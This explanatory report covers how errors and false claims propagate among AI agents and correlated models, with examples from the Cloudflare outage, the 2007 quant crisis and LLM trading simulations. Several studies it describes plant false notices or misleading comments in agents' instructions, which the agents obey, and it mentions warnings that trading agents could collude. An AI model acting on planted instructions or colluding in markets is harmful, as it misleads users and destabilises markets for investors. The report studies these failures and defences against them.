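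In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He discussed the subject again on November 11, 2026, in a speech titled "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Hall thought autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The full committee's assessment that month also covered the danger of many agents reacting to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

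These warnings are about what could happen, and they don't contradict what Hall told the committee a year earlier. The Flash Crash required only a fixed rule with a bad input, without any learning, so mistaken amplification has already happened across a whole market. The evidence for collusion between learning agents so far comes from models.

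## How errors pass between software components and AI agents

In the Flash Crash, trading programs affected each other through prices that anyone could see. Many programs are connected more directly, with the output of one becoming the input of the next. The receiving program usually gets a finished result, such as a file, a number or a command, with no indication of how uncertain it is. It then acts on the result as fact, even if the result was uncertain or the sending program never checked it.

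### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. On November 18, 2025, much of this network failed for about three hours, and people trying to reach its customers' sites saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day and called the outage its worst since 2019.

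The trouble involved a machine-learning model that scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. Customers can use the scores to decide which requests to block. The model depends on a "feature file", which lists the traits it uses to predict. Because attackers change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare's systems rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network.

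At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced the file. The program that built the file asked for the columns of a certain table but didn't specify which database to look in. Until then it had been able to see only one. After the change it could also see an underlying copy, so it listed many features more than once. The model normally used about 60 features, and the receiving software allowed at most 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit these numbers.)

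The effect depended on which version of the proxy, the software that handles each request, a customer was using. The newer version crashed because the file exceeded the limit and its code couldn't handle that error, so visitors got an error page. The older version kept running but couldn't calculate scores properly, so it gave all traffic a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots turned away many genuine visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

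The older version's failure was less visible, but it shows more clearly how a handoff can lose information. The zero meant that no valid score was available, but the customers' blocking rules could not distinguish this from a confident judgment that the visitor was a bot.

Finding the cause took almost three hours. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each rebuild could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. This looked like an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down by coincidence. An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, but engineers did not stop distributing new files until 14:24. A good file restored most traffic by 14:30. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also found that the errors occurred when the bot management software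 evaluated a request.

The failure spread to services that relied on the proxy, including the one that let customers log in to Cloudflare's control panel. During the recovery, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the panel for most of an hour.

Cloudflare attributed the failure to an ordinary software fault that did not involve an overconfident model. Overconfidence was only implied by the program's design. Crashing on an oversized file is reasonable only if such a file is almost impossible, and the programmers seem to have assumed this because the file came from the company's own systems. Cloudflare's first listed remedy was to check its own configuration files as strictly as it would check files from users. Sending each new file to a small part of the network first could also have limited the damage.

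### What a handoff leaves out

AI agents lose information in the same way when they divide up a job. Suppose one agent looks up a customer's account and a second pays a refund into it. The first must choose one account number before the second can start. If two customers have the same name, the choice may be little better than a guess, but the number looks the same as if there had been only one match. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the tidy form of such a result makes it easier to trust than it should be.

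A handoff that omits how reliable each result is can lose money even when the second agent knows how reliable the first one is overall. Suppose that in 90 cases out of 100 the name is unique and the lookup is right 99% of the time, while in the other ten it is right only 60% of the time. Overall it is right 95.1% of the time. If a wrong refund loses ten times what a correct one gains, the threshold for acting is 91%, so the second agent pays all 100 refunds. It gains about 95 units and loses 49, for a net gain of 46. If it knew which ten cases were doubtful and left them alone, the net gain would be 80. The 95.1% figure is perfectly calibrated on average, but it doesn't let the second agent distinguish the reliable cases from the doubtful ones.

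The obvious remedy is to pass on the uncertainty along with the result. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, adding an uncertainty signal reduced the receiving agent's overconfidence in every model they tested. But they don't think a single percentage is enough, because the receiver can't tell from it why the result is uncertain, or whether to try again, ask a question or look for more evidence. They propose passing on part of the sending model's internal state, which would carry more information but be harder for people to inspect.

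*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that when one part of a system passes a percentage to another, the number may stay the same while what it refers to gets lost. For example, an agent might be 90% sure that a company's report gives its sales as $4 million. If the next agent records a 90% chance that sales were $4 million, it has left out the possibility that the report is wrong.

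Signals of uncertainty can also weaken when one agent relays another's message. The second agent can be almost certain that it is repeating a figure correctly when the figure itself is doubtful, and the usual measures of uncertainty cover only a model's confidence in its own output. *Lost in Communication*, a 2026 workshop paper, calls this weakening "vanishing uncertainty" and studies it by having one agent relay another's reply.

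Better messages solve only part of the problem, because the receiver also has to use them. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separated the two difficulties in controlled tasks and found that LLMs sometimes struggled even when messages contained everything they needed. Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang write in *DebUnc* that confident-sounding wrong answers can mislead agents in a debate, partly because the agents don't consider how confident their peers are. Their system either states each agent's confidence in words or changes how much weight the receiving model gives to each agent's text.

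### The arithmetic of chains

Small error rates add up over a long series of handoffs. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.98^20, or 67%. For 100 steps it is 13%. For a 95% chance that all 20 are right, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that nobody corrects them and that any one of them ruins the result. Each assumption can fail.

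Errors often cluster in difficult tasks, which makes the chain more reliable than the formula suggests. Suppose each step is right 99.5% of the time in 90% of tasks, and 84.5% of the time in the other 10%, the difficult ones. The average is still 98% per step, but 82% of tasks succeed instead of 67%. Nearly all the difficult tasks fail, and they account for more than half of the failures.

The 98% may also be too high if it comes from testing each step separately, because handoffs can add errors. If each of the 19 handoffs between 20 steps preserves the necessary information 99% of the time, the overall success rate drops from 67% to 55%.

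Correction has the opposite effect. If a reviewer catches and fixes half of the errors after each step, the error rate falls to 1% and the chain succeeds 82% of the time. But a reviewer can also spoil correct work, and at 98% accuracy there are 49 correct results for every wrong one. A reviewer that fixes half the errors and spoils just 1% of the correct results leaves the success rate almost unchanged. In general, if a reviewer fixes a share *a* of wrong results and spoils a share *b* of correct ones, reviewing helps only when accuracy beforehand is below

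*a*/(*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 50% and *b* is 1%, this limit is just over 98%. A reviewer has to be more careful when the original work is better.

How easily agents' errors can be corrected depends on the kind of work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that software development suits agents because programs can test the results and errors are soon found. Long-term planning gives no such feedback, so early errors compound with every later step.

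A chain can also fail when every step is executed correctly. An agent might plan to answer a question by searching a database that doesn't contain the answer, and carry out each search perfectly. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin et al., 2026) attributes such failures to agents being too confident that their plans can work. It proposes favoring plans whose ratings stay stable when agents with different information judge them. This method raised the success rate by an average of 9.75% across six benchmarks.

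### A model of how a false claim spreads

Agents often share messages in a network rather than a chain, so a false claim can reach the same agent by several routes and return to the agent that started it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a model similar to those used for infectious diseases. In this model, an agent has "adopted" a false claim if it states the claim or relies on it.

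The model has two rates. The adoption rate, β, is the chance that reading one message from an agent that has adopted the claim leads the reader to adopt it too. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, for instance because it checks the facts. If *s* is the probability that an agent has adopted the claim, its value in the next round is

(1 − δ)*s* + (1 − *s*) × [1 − the product of (1 − β*s*ⱼ)]

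where the product covers every agent *j* whose messages this agent reads, and *s*ⱼ is the probability that agent *j* has adopted the claim. The first part is the chance of having adopted the claim already and kept it. The second is the chance of adopting it now from at least one of the others.

While few agents have adopted the claim, it spreads if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ is the spectral radius of the network. One way to understand ρ is to imagine that every agent forwards each message it gets to everyone who reads its output. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of messages then grows per round in the long run. In a fully connected group of five, each message becomes four, so ρ is 4. In a group with one coordinator and four workers who talk only to the coordinator, the number is multiplied alternately by four and by one, so ρ is 2.

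For a fully connected group of five, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. The left side of the test is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above 0.025. If each agent starts with a 1% chance of having adopted the claim, that chance rises in the model to 2.4% after one round, 5.8% after two, 14% after three, 29% after four, 55% after five and 80% after six. Raising δ alone couldn't prevent the early growth, because δ can't exceed 1. Even if the agents dropped false claims half the time, β would have to be below 0.125 to prevent it.

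These estimates measure copying more than belief. To fit the model, the researchers gave the agents a random codeword and counted an agent as having adopted it once it appeared in the agent's output. A meaningless codeword gives an agent nothing to disagree with, which may be one reason recovery was so rare.

The test also fails for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. In a chain of five, every forwarded message reaches the end and stops within four rounds, so ρ is zero and β × ρ can never exceed δ. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents on average. This is possible because ρ measures whether an error can keep multiplying, which requires a loop, while an error can reach every agent in a chain in a single pass. How far it spreads depends on how likely each agent is to pass it on. The fitted β was 0.92, so a single pass would carry an error through all four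 handoffs 72% of the time.

A more realistic test gave similar results. The researchers put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, in systems built with six popular frameworks. Although the groups included a reviewer, every agent ended up relying on the notice with five of the frameworks, and 89% did with the sixth. The agents probably had little reason to doubt a plausible notice and little means of checking it.

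In groups with a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent in both systems tested. When an error began with a worker, only 10% of agents adopted it in one system and 16% in the other.

### Checking claims before they spread

Xie and colleagues also built a filter that sits between the agents and leaves their connections unchanged. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass through. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter returns the message to its sender, with the evidence, for rewriting. It classes all other claims as uncertain and handles them according to its mode. The fastest mode labels them as unverified and sends them on, the middle mode checks only those from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strictest mode checks all of them.

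The researchers planted one false claim in each group's messages and recorded how often the final result was free of it. Because a system can avoid errors by producing nothing, they also counted how often the result was both free of the claim and usable. Computing use is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that LLMs read and write.

| Protection | Free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
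|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Existing filter for whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| New filter, labels uncertain claims | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| New filter, checks influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| New filter, checks everything | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

The new filter's cheapest mode provided most of the benefit. Checking every uncertain claim nearly tripled the filter's cost but raised the share of usable results by only five percentage points.

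Detecting suspect claims barely helped unless the filter also blocked them or sent them back. With no protection, about 2% of results were free of the false claim. A version that only identified suspect claims raised this to about 3% and used almost five times as many tokens.

The filter worked mainly by lowering the adoption rate, β. In a fully connected group of four agents, where ρ is 3, the fitted β fell from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents that had adopted the claim by the end fell from 76% to 17% in the fastest mode and 8% in the strictest. The fitted δ also fell, from 0.10 to zero, so β × ρ was above δ with and without the filter, and the spreading test alone would have shown no benefit. But early growth slowed from 68% a round to 15%, and the agents finished their work before the claim could spread far. The researchers describe the test as a rough guide, not a calibrated predictor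 of risk.

Most of the planted claims were worded to look credible, so the percentages may not apply to accidental errors. The filter also needs a source to check claims against. The researchers had built a knowledge base for their tasks, but a company using agents on new problems may not have one.

### Predicting the damage from single agents

Testing a whole group of agents with every possible error would be slow and expensive. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the damage an error would do by testing how each agent responds. They ran the same question with and without a planted error, then measured how much each agent's input and output changed. If one agent passes on 80% of a change and the next passes on half of what it gets, 40% should reach the end. Their method, REPA, makes this calculation for several kinds of error at once and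 adds up the effects along every route through the group.

The researchers tested REPA on six ways of organizing agents: a sequence, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a group with feedback and a mesh in which agents exchange messages widely. They used REPA to rank the conditions by how strongly they responded to errors, then compared this with the measured ranking. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.84. A direct statistical prediction that ignored the intermediate steps reached 0.47.

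REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the response. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct prediction. In a wider test across ten subjects, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The method can therefore help a developer choose between two designs, but it can't reliably predict how much harm an error will do in either.

In the same experiments, the effect of an error depended on where it entered. When the researchers gave it to a single agent, the accuracy of the final answers fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When they put it in the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. An error in the shared input can lead all the agents to make the same mistake before they communicate, and no other agent has the correct version.

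The predictions also helped with repairs. The method found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose work had changed most. In a separate test on questions without planted errors, giving retrieved evidence to only one agent, selected by REPA, raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and token use by 16% compared with giving no evidence.

### When added agents correct errors

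Later agents don't always pass errors on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new one. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false claims fell by more than a third, from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed some true statements along with many doubtful ones.

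Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, measured correction and corruption separately. They made 20 agents by pairing each of four small models with five prompt styles, then had groups of agents answer questions independently and again after communicating. The table shows the results for a debate in which each agent saw the others' answers once and could change its own. The accuracy in the second column is inferred from the published figures.

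| Questions | Right before debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 71% | 40% | 5% | +7.4 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 22% | 11% | 26% | +3.2 points |
| Expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 41% | 20% | 19% | +4.2 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81% | 55% | 6% | +5.9 points |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 59% | 29% | 15% | +2.8 points |

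Debate improved accuracy on all five tests. But on the mathematics questions, the reviewing formula gives an accuracy limit of 55/(55 + 6), or about 90%. If stronger agents that were 95% accurate corrected and spoiled answers at these rates, debate would lower their accuracy. Stronger agents might well spoil fewer answers, which is a reason to measure both rates again whenever the models change. Earlier studies cited in *On the Uncertainty of Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that on some tasks a single agent does as well as a group or better.

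A group seems more likely to correct an error when its members have independent evidence. The agents in the trivia and mathematics tests could check an answer by recalling the fact or redoing the sum. Agents that read a notice about a change of data source could do neither, and almost all of them adopted it. This would also explain why an error given to one agent did much less harm in Yu and colleagues' tests than an error in the shared input.

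A good estimate of risk therefore has to allow for the receiver correcting the sender's errors. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) tracks uncertainty from agent to agent while they work, which could let an operator step in early, but under its rules a less reliable sender can never make the receiver's answer look safer. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three events at a handoff: the receiver adopts an error, corrects an error, or wrongly overrides a correct answer. Its model estimates one effect for a correct sender and another for a mistaken one, then weights them by the probability that the sender was wrong. A receiver's estimated risk can therefore go down if it rejects a message that was probably false.

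Analyzing these exchanges helped identify wrong final answers. Across three ways of organizing four agents, the method raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average over the main baseline, which used only the receiving agent's side. The improvement is modest, and the method can assess a handoff only after the receiver has replied, but it could still stop a doubtful result before anyone acts on it.

### Agreement after discussion

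Many systems treat agreement between agents as a measure of confidence, so an answer with 12 votes out of 15 counts as 80% certain. Huang and colleagues found that this figure can be too high or too low.

When agents work independently, the share that agree on an answer can understate the chance that it is correct. Suppose six of 15 agents give the same answer to a mathematics problem and the other nine each give a different one. The most common answer has only 40% of the votes, but it is probably right because six agents are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance. The researchers found this effect, which they call "diversity-induced under-confidence", when independent agents answered the school mathematics questions.

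Communication can make a group overconfident. If the first agent in a chain makes a persuasive mistake and 11 others follow it, the answer gets the same 80% of the votes as it would if 12 agents had reached it separately. This happened on the questions about common misconceptions. In chains, 32% of the agents that had been right on their own became wrong after reading earlier answers. Others improved, so average accuracy rose only 0.6 points, but the votes became a much worse guide to whether the group was right.

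Two agents also tended more strongly to be right or wrong on the same questions when they could read more of each other's work. Compared with independent agents, this correlation was about 18 points higher in chains, 12 points higher in debates, and only 1 point higher in groups with a coordinator, where the other agents never saw each other's answers.

Communication didn't make calibration worse overall. Averaged over the five tests, the calibration error of the vote share was 14.6 points for debates, 18.0 for independent agents and 19.5 for chains. Discussion draws votes together, which probably helps when independent agents are too divided over a correct answer and hurts when they converge on a wrong one. The calibration error of chains varied most between tests, so testing them only on trivia questions could badly mislead a designer.

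Simple recalibration of the vote share cut the average calibration error from 18.0 points to 7.0. The AUROC stayed at about 0.73 because recalibration couldn't show whether a particular 80% share came from independent work or imitation. The researchers' own method compares each group's answers after communication with the answers the same agents gave independently. It lowered the calibration error slightly further, to 5.6 points, and raised the AUROC to 0.84. This method requires the agents to answer each question alone as well as together. A debate already starts with a round of independent answers, so its operator only needs to keep them.

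## Many systems making the same mistake at once

The agents in the previous section picked up errors from each other's messages. Systems that never communicate can also fail together, because they learned from similar data, follow similar rules or read the same false report. Testing each system alone doesn't reveal this danger, because it depends on how their errors combine.

### Why shared errors do not average out

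Averaging several estimates usually improves accuracy, because some are too high and others too low. Errors in the same direction don't cancel.

Suppose *N* systems estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance σ² (its standard deviation squared), and the errors of any two systems have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. (The previous section used ρ for the spectral radius, which is a different quantity.) The variance of the total error is the sum of *N* variances, each equal to σ², and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

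[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²]/*N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

If *N* systems each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*. Adding systems shrinks the second term towards zero, but the variance never falls below ρσ². If ten programs value a house with independent errors of 5%, their average has an error of about 1.6%. With a correlation of 0.5, the error is about 3.7%, and using a thousand programs would only lower it to 3.5%.

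Averaging *N* systems whose errors have correlation ρ is as accurate as averaging *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent ones. This effective number of systems can never exceed 1/ρ, however large *N* is.

| Number of systems | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.48 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 2.1 | 1.25 |

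The 0.48 column comes from an experiment on trading decisions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured a variance of 0.021 for a single LLM and calculated that averaging many LLMs could not reduce it below 0.010. Averaging any number of these models therefore reduces variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

Anyone who treats ten such models as independent will be overconfident in their average. They will expect its variance to be 10% of a single model's, but it is 53%, so the typical error will be 2.3 times as large as they expect.

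Majority votes have a floor too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives a formula for how often an unlimited number of voters would choose the wrong answer if each is wrong with probability α:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the majority's error rate can't fall below about 12%, however many models vote. A majority of just 15 independent models with the same individual error rate would be wrong only 0.4% of the time. If each model is wrong more than half the time, adding models makes the majority wrong more often.

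Requiring more than a simple majority may not solve the problem. If models tend to approve the same bad cases, a stricter rule blocks few of them but still rejects good ones. Li and Hai (2026) studied how many approvals to require in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models on four yes-or-no screening tests. Setting the number according to how serious each kind of mistake is, while treating errors as independent, cut losses by 13% compared with a simple majority. The overall reduction was about 16%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from weighing the seriousness of the mistakes.

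### How alike language models' errors are

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. To measure shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

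Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. After allowing for other factors, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second. Accuracy made a larger difference on the first leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair.

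Some of this similarity may come from the questions. A strong model may miss only questions with one very tempting wrong answer, while a weak model also misses easy questions in many different ways. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for some wrong answers being closer to the truth than others.

Shared mistakes undermine majority votes, whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which one. The coding agents that predicted their own success showed a similar false agreement.

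Averaging one model's repeated answers removes only its random errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. After subtracting a model's average error on a question, the researchers found that its repeated answers were almost uncorrelated, so the remaining errors would average out. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme cases. Errors were not clearly more similar between models from the same family than between other models.

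A high correlation between models' errors can exaggerate how much they share a flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where an error is the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures may explain the correlations. But two perfect forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will also have identical errors, because both errors depend on the same toss. Some of the correlation between the models probably comes from events that nobody could have predicted.

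### What similar errors do to job applicants

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms ranked applicants for the same job, each using an LLM chosen at random. Every firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuited to the job. But when one firm's model underrates a good applicant, the other firms' models may also underrate them.

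The effect was different when each firm could hire only one person. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs tended to get firms they preferred, because the top-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose. Firms did worst with a single shared LLM. They did best with the latest models from different companies, whose greater accuracy outweighed the similarity of their errors.

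Models that make similar errors are also less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as correct, their estimates of weaker models' accuracy were too high, because the judge and the model it was marking often made the same mistake.

### The hedge funds of August 2007

In August 2007 a group of computer-driven hedge funds sold similar holdings at the same time. They bought shares their models rated highly and sold short roughly equal amounts of those rated poorly, so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market would mostly cancel out. On August 7 and 8 the S&P 500 rose, but the funds lost heavily. By the following week, newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far.

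The funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple, similar strategy. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold short the best-performing ones. The strategy lost 6.85% from August 7 to 9, then regained 5.92% on August 10. The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on how much the strategy's daily returns had varied in 2006. A fund that borrowed money to double the strategy's returns would have lost about 14%.

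Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on sub-prime mortgages. Selling its shares pushed their prices down, and buying back shares it had sold short pushed those prices up. Other funds with similar positions lost money and reduced those positions, which moved prices further in the same directions. The rebound supports this explanation, since prices would probably not have recovered so quickly if the funds had been wrong about the companies.

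In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined about 805 million trades. They dated the main sell-off to the morning of August 6, after a shorter one on August 1, and found signs that funds had been closing positions since July. Traders who normally stood ready to buy and sell seem to have begun withdrawing on August 8, when the funds needed them most. Khandani and Lo stress that all this evidence is indirect.

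They attribute the losses to overlapping holdings and forced sales, not faulty algorithms. The overconfidence was in the estimates of risk. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said his firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If price changes followed a normal distribution, even one such move would be practically impossible, so the assumed distribution was far too narrow. Rothman, an analyst, concluded at the time that the risk models had not allowed for computer-driven funds becoming an asset class of their own. A model based on past share prices can miss the danger that many other funds own the same shares and may have to sell them on the same day.

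Borrowing made this danger worse. The simulated strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money competed for the same profits. Khandani and Lo think funds borrowed more to keep their returns up, which left them less able to wait for prices to recover.

### LLM traders with shared information

Ross and colleagues tested whether LLMs might create a similar problem. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, as well as recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, then separated the part of each decision that responded to the price gap from the rest.

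If a share worth $120 costs $100, a trader should buy it, and buying helps correct the price. A trader may also react to a rising trend or a worrying headline. These other reactions largely cancel out across many traders if they are independent, but they move the price if they are correlated.

The higher two models scored on general tests of ability, the more strongly their other reactions correlated. A pair's average ability and whether its models had the same provider together explained 47% to 58% of the differences in correlation between the 21 pairs. Having the same provider made no significant difference by itself. Because each model appears in six pairs, the statistical evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

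Ross and colleagues conclude that better models can make a system riskier, but higher correlation alone doesn't show this. The floor is ρσ², and a more capable model may have a smaller σ². If ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while σ² halves from 0.03 to 0.015, the floor falls from 0.012 to 0.009. Some of the shared reactions may also have been sensible, since analysts' views and trends can contain useful information.

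The researchers then simulated a market for a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from $100 to $120 after about a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Each market contained one type of LLM trader and "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. They varied the share of LLM traders from none to all and measured tracking error, the average gap between the price and the true value.

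When information was accurate, tracking error fell steadily for all three models tested as the share of LLM traders rose. When all the traders were LLMs, the average gap was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet did worst because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap. The agents' similar behavior helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

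In another set of runs, the researchers added eight false comments to every agent's instructions each round, all saying that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower estimate. When the true value rose to $120 and the price was still near $100, an agent that believed the comments would value the asset at about $92 to $96 and sell when it should have bought.

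When all the traders were LLMs, tracking error reached five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price towards the true value, whereas every order did when the traders saw the same number of neutral comments. The LLMs gave no probability that the comments were true, but trading on them implied far too much confidence in a source they couldn't check.

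This is a severe test because eight unanimous comments with a direct instruction are more like a coordinated attack than ordinary bad news, and the market had no informed traders who could profit by correcting the price. The researchers ran each condition only five times with accurate information and three times with the false comments. Each market contained only one type of LLM, so the runs don't show whether mixing models would have helped. Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model on their list, is now several generations old, and newer models might be harder to mislead.

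### Shared risk rules

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, describes a different danger, using a simulation of AI agents that manage savings for many clients. In the main runs, these clients together hold 5% of a market of 20 large US stocks. The agents follow mathematical rules and are not LLMs. Each agent's view of a stock has one part common to all AI providers, one specific to its provider and one specific to its client.

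When one provider serves about 80% of clients, the effective number of independent views is 2.0. Even with unlimited equally popular providers, it would be only 3.5. These figures don't independently confirm Ross and colleagues' result, because Kohli took the 0.48 correlation between providers from them.

Many of the agents also follow automatic rules that protect clients from large losses. Half have a volatility target, which makes them sell shares when prices swing too much. Suppose a client has $100,000 in shares and a target of 10%. If volatility rises to 12.5%, the agent cuts the holding to $80,000. In addition, 30% of the agents follow a rule that halves a client's holdings after a 15% loss. Each rule makes sense for one client, but a designer who ignores the other clients implicitly assumes there will be enough buyers when many agents sell on the same day.

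Kohli measured how far the agents pushed down the whole market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The table shows how several changes affected this "tail loss".

| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | +0.2% |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| Capping agents' share of trading during heavy activity | −35% |
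| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

The 0.2% increase is too small to distinguish from zero. The random changes backfired because they made the agents trade much more. Combining the last three changes worked best and had no measurable cost to clients. In the combination, the trading cap took effect on only 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when used alone, because the other changes had already spread out most of the selling.

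The best remedy depended on which rule the agents followed. When all agents used volatility targets, varying their settings cut tail losses by 65%, while slower trading cut them by 19%. When all agents sold after losses, slower trading cut tail losses by 34%. Varying the settings had no clear effect in that case because clients' different holdings already made them reach the loss limit at different times.

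Most of the damage came from the agents selling together rather than from a growing feedback loop. Even in a harsher version, where every agent followed the risk rules and price changes were proportional to sales, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06, which means feedback adds about 6% to the original price change.

Speed mattered too. The AI agents caused tail losses about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those of an automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of the slower 2008 decline, they sold early and did not lower the market's lowest point.

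### Why the two simulations differ

Much of the difference comes from the number of assets. In Ross and colleagues' market, agents that rate the asset as overpriced can only sell it or stay out. In Kohli's market, they can sell one stock and buy another. If a thousand clients each move $20 from share A to share B, they sell $20,000 of A but buy $20,000 of B, so there is no net selling across the market. If a risk rule makes each client sell $10 of each share, the market as a whole faces $20,000 of net selling.

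When Kohli made agents act more strongly on their views, the largest price distortions between stocks grew by 36%, while the market-wide tail loss hardly changed. Kohli's main measure therefore leaves out much of the harm that shared views can do to individual stocks. Ross and colleagues' market is more like one of Kohli's stocks than like Kohli's whole market.

The simulations also make different assumptions about why agents sell. Kohli gave the agents risk rules that make them sell after losses or large price swings, while Ross and colleagues did not. Kohli's agents also form separate views on each stock in normal conditions, so they are unlikely to want to sell all 20 at once. A shared fear of recession could make agents want to do so, whichever providers they used.

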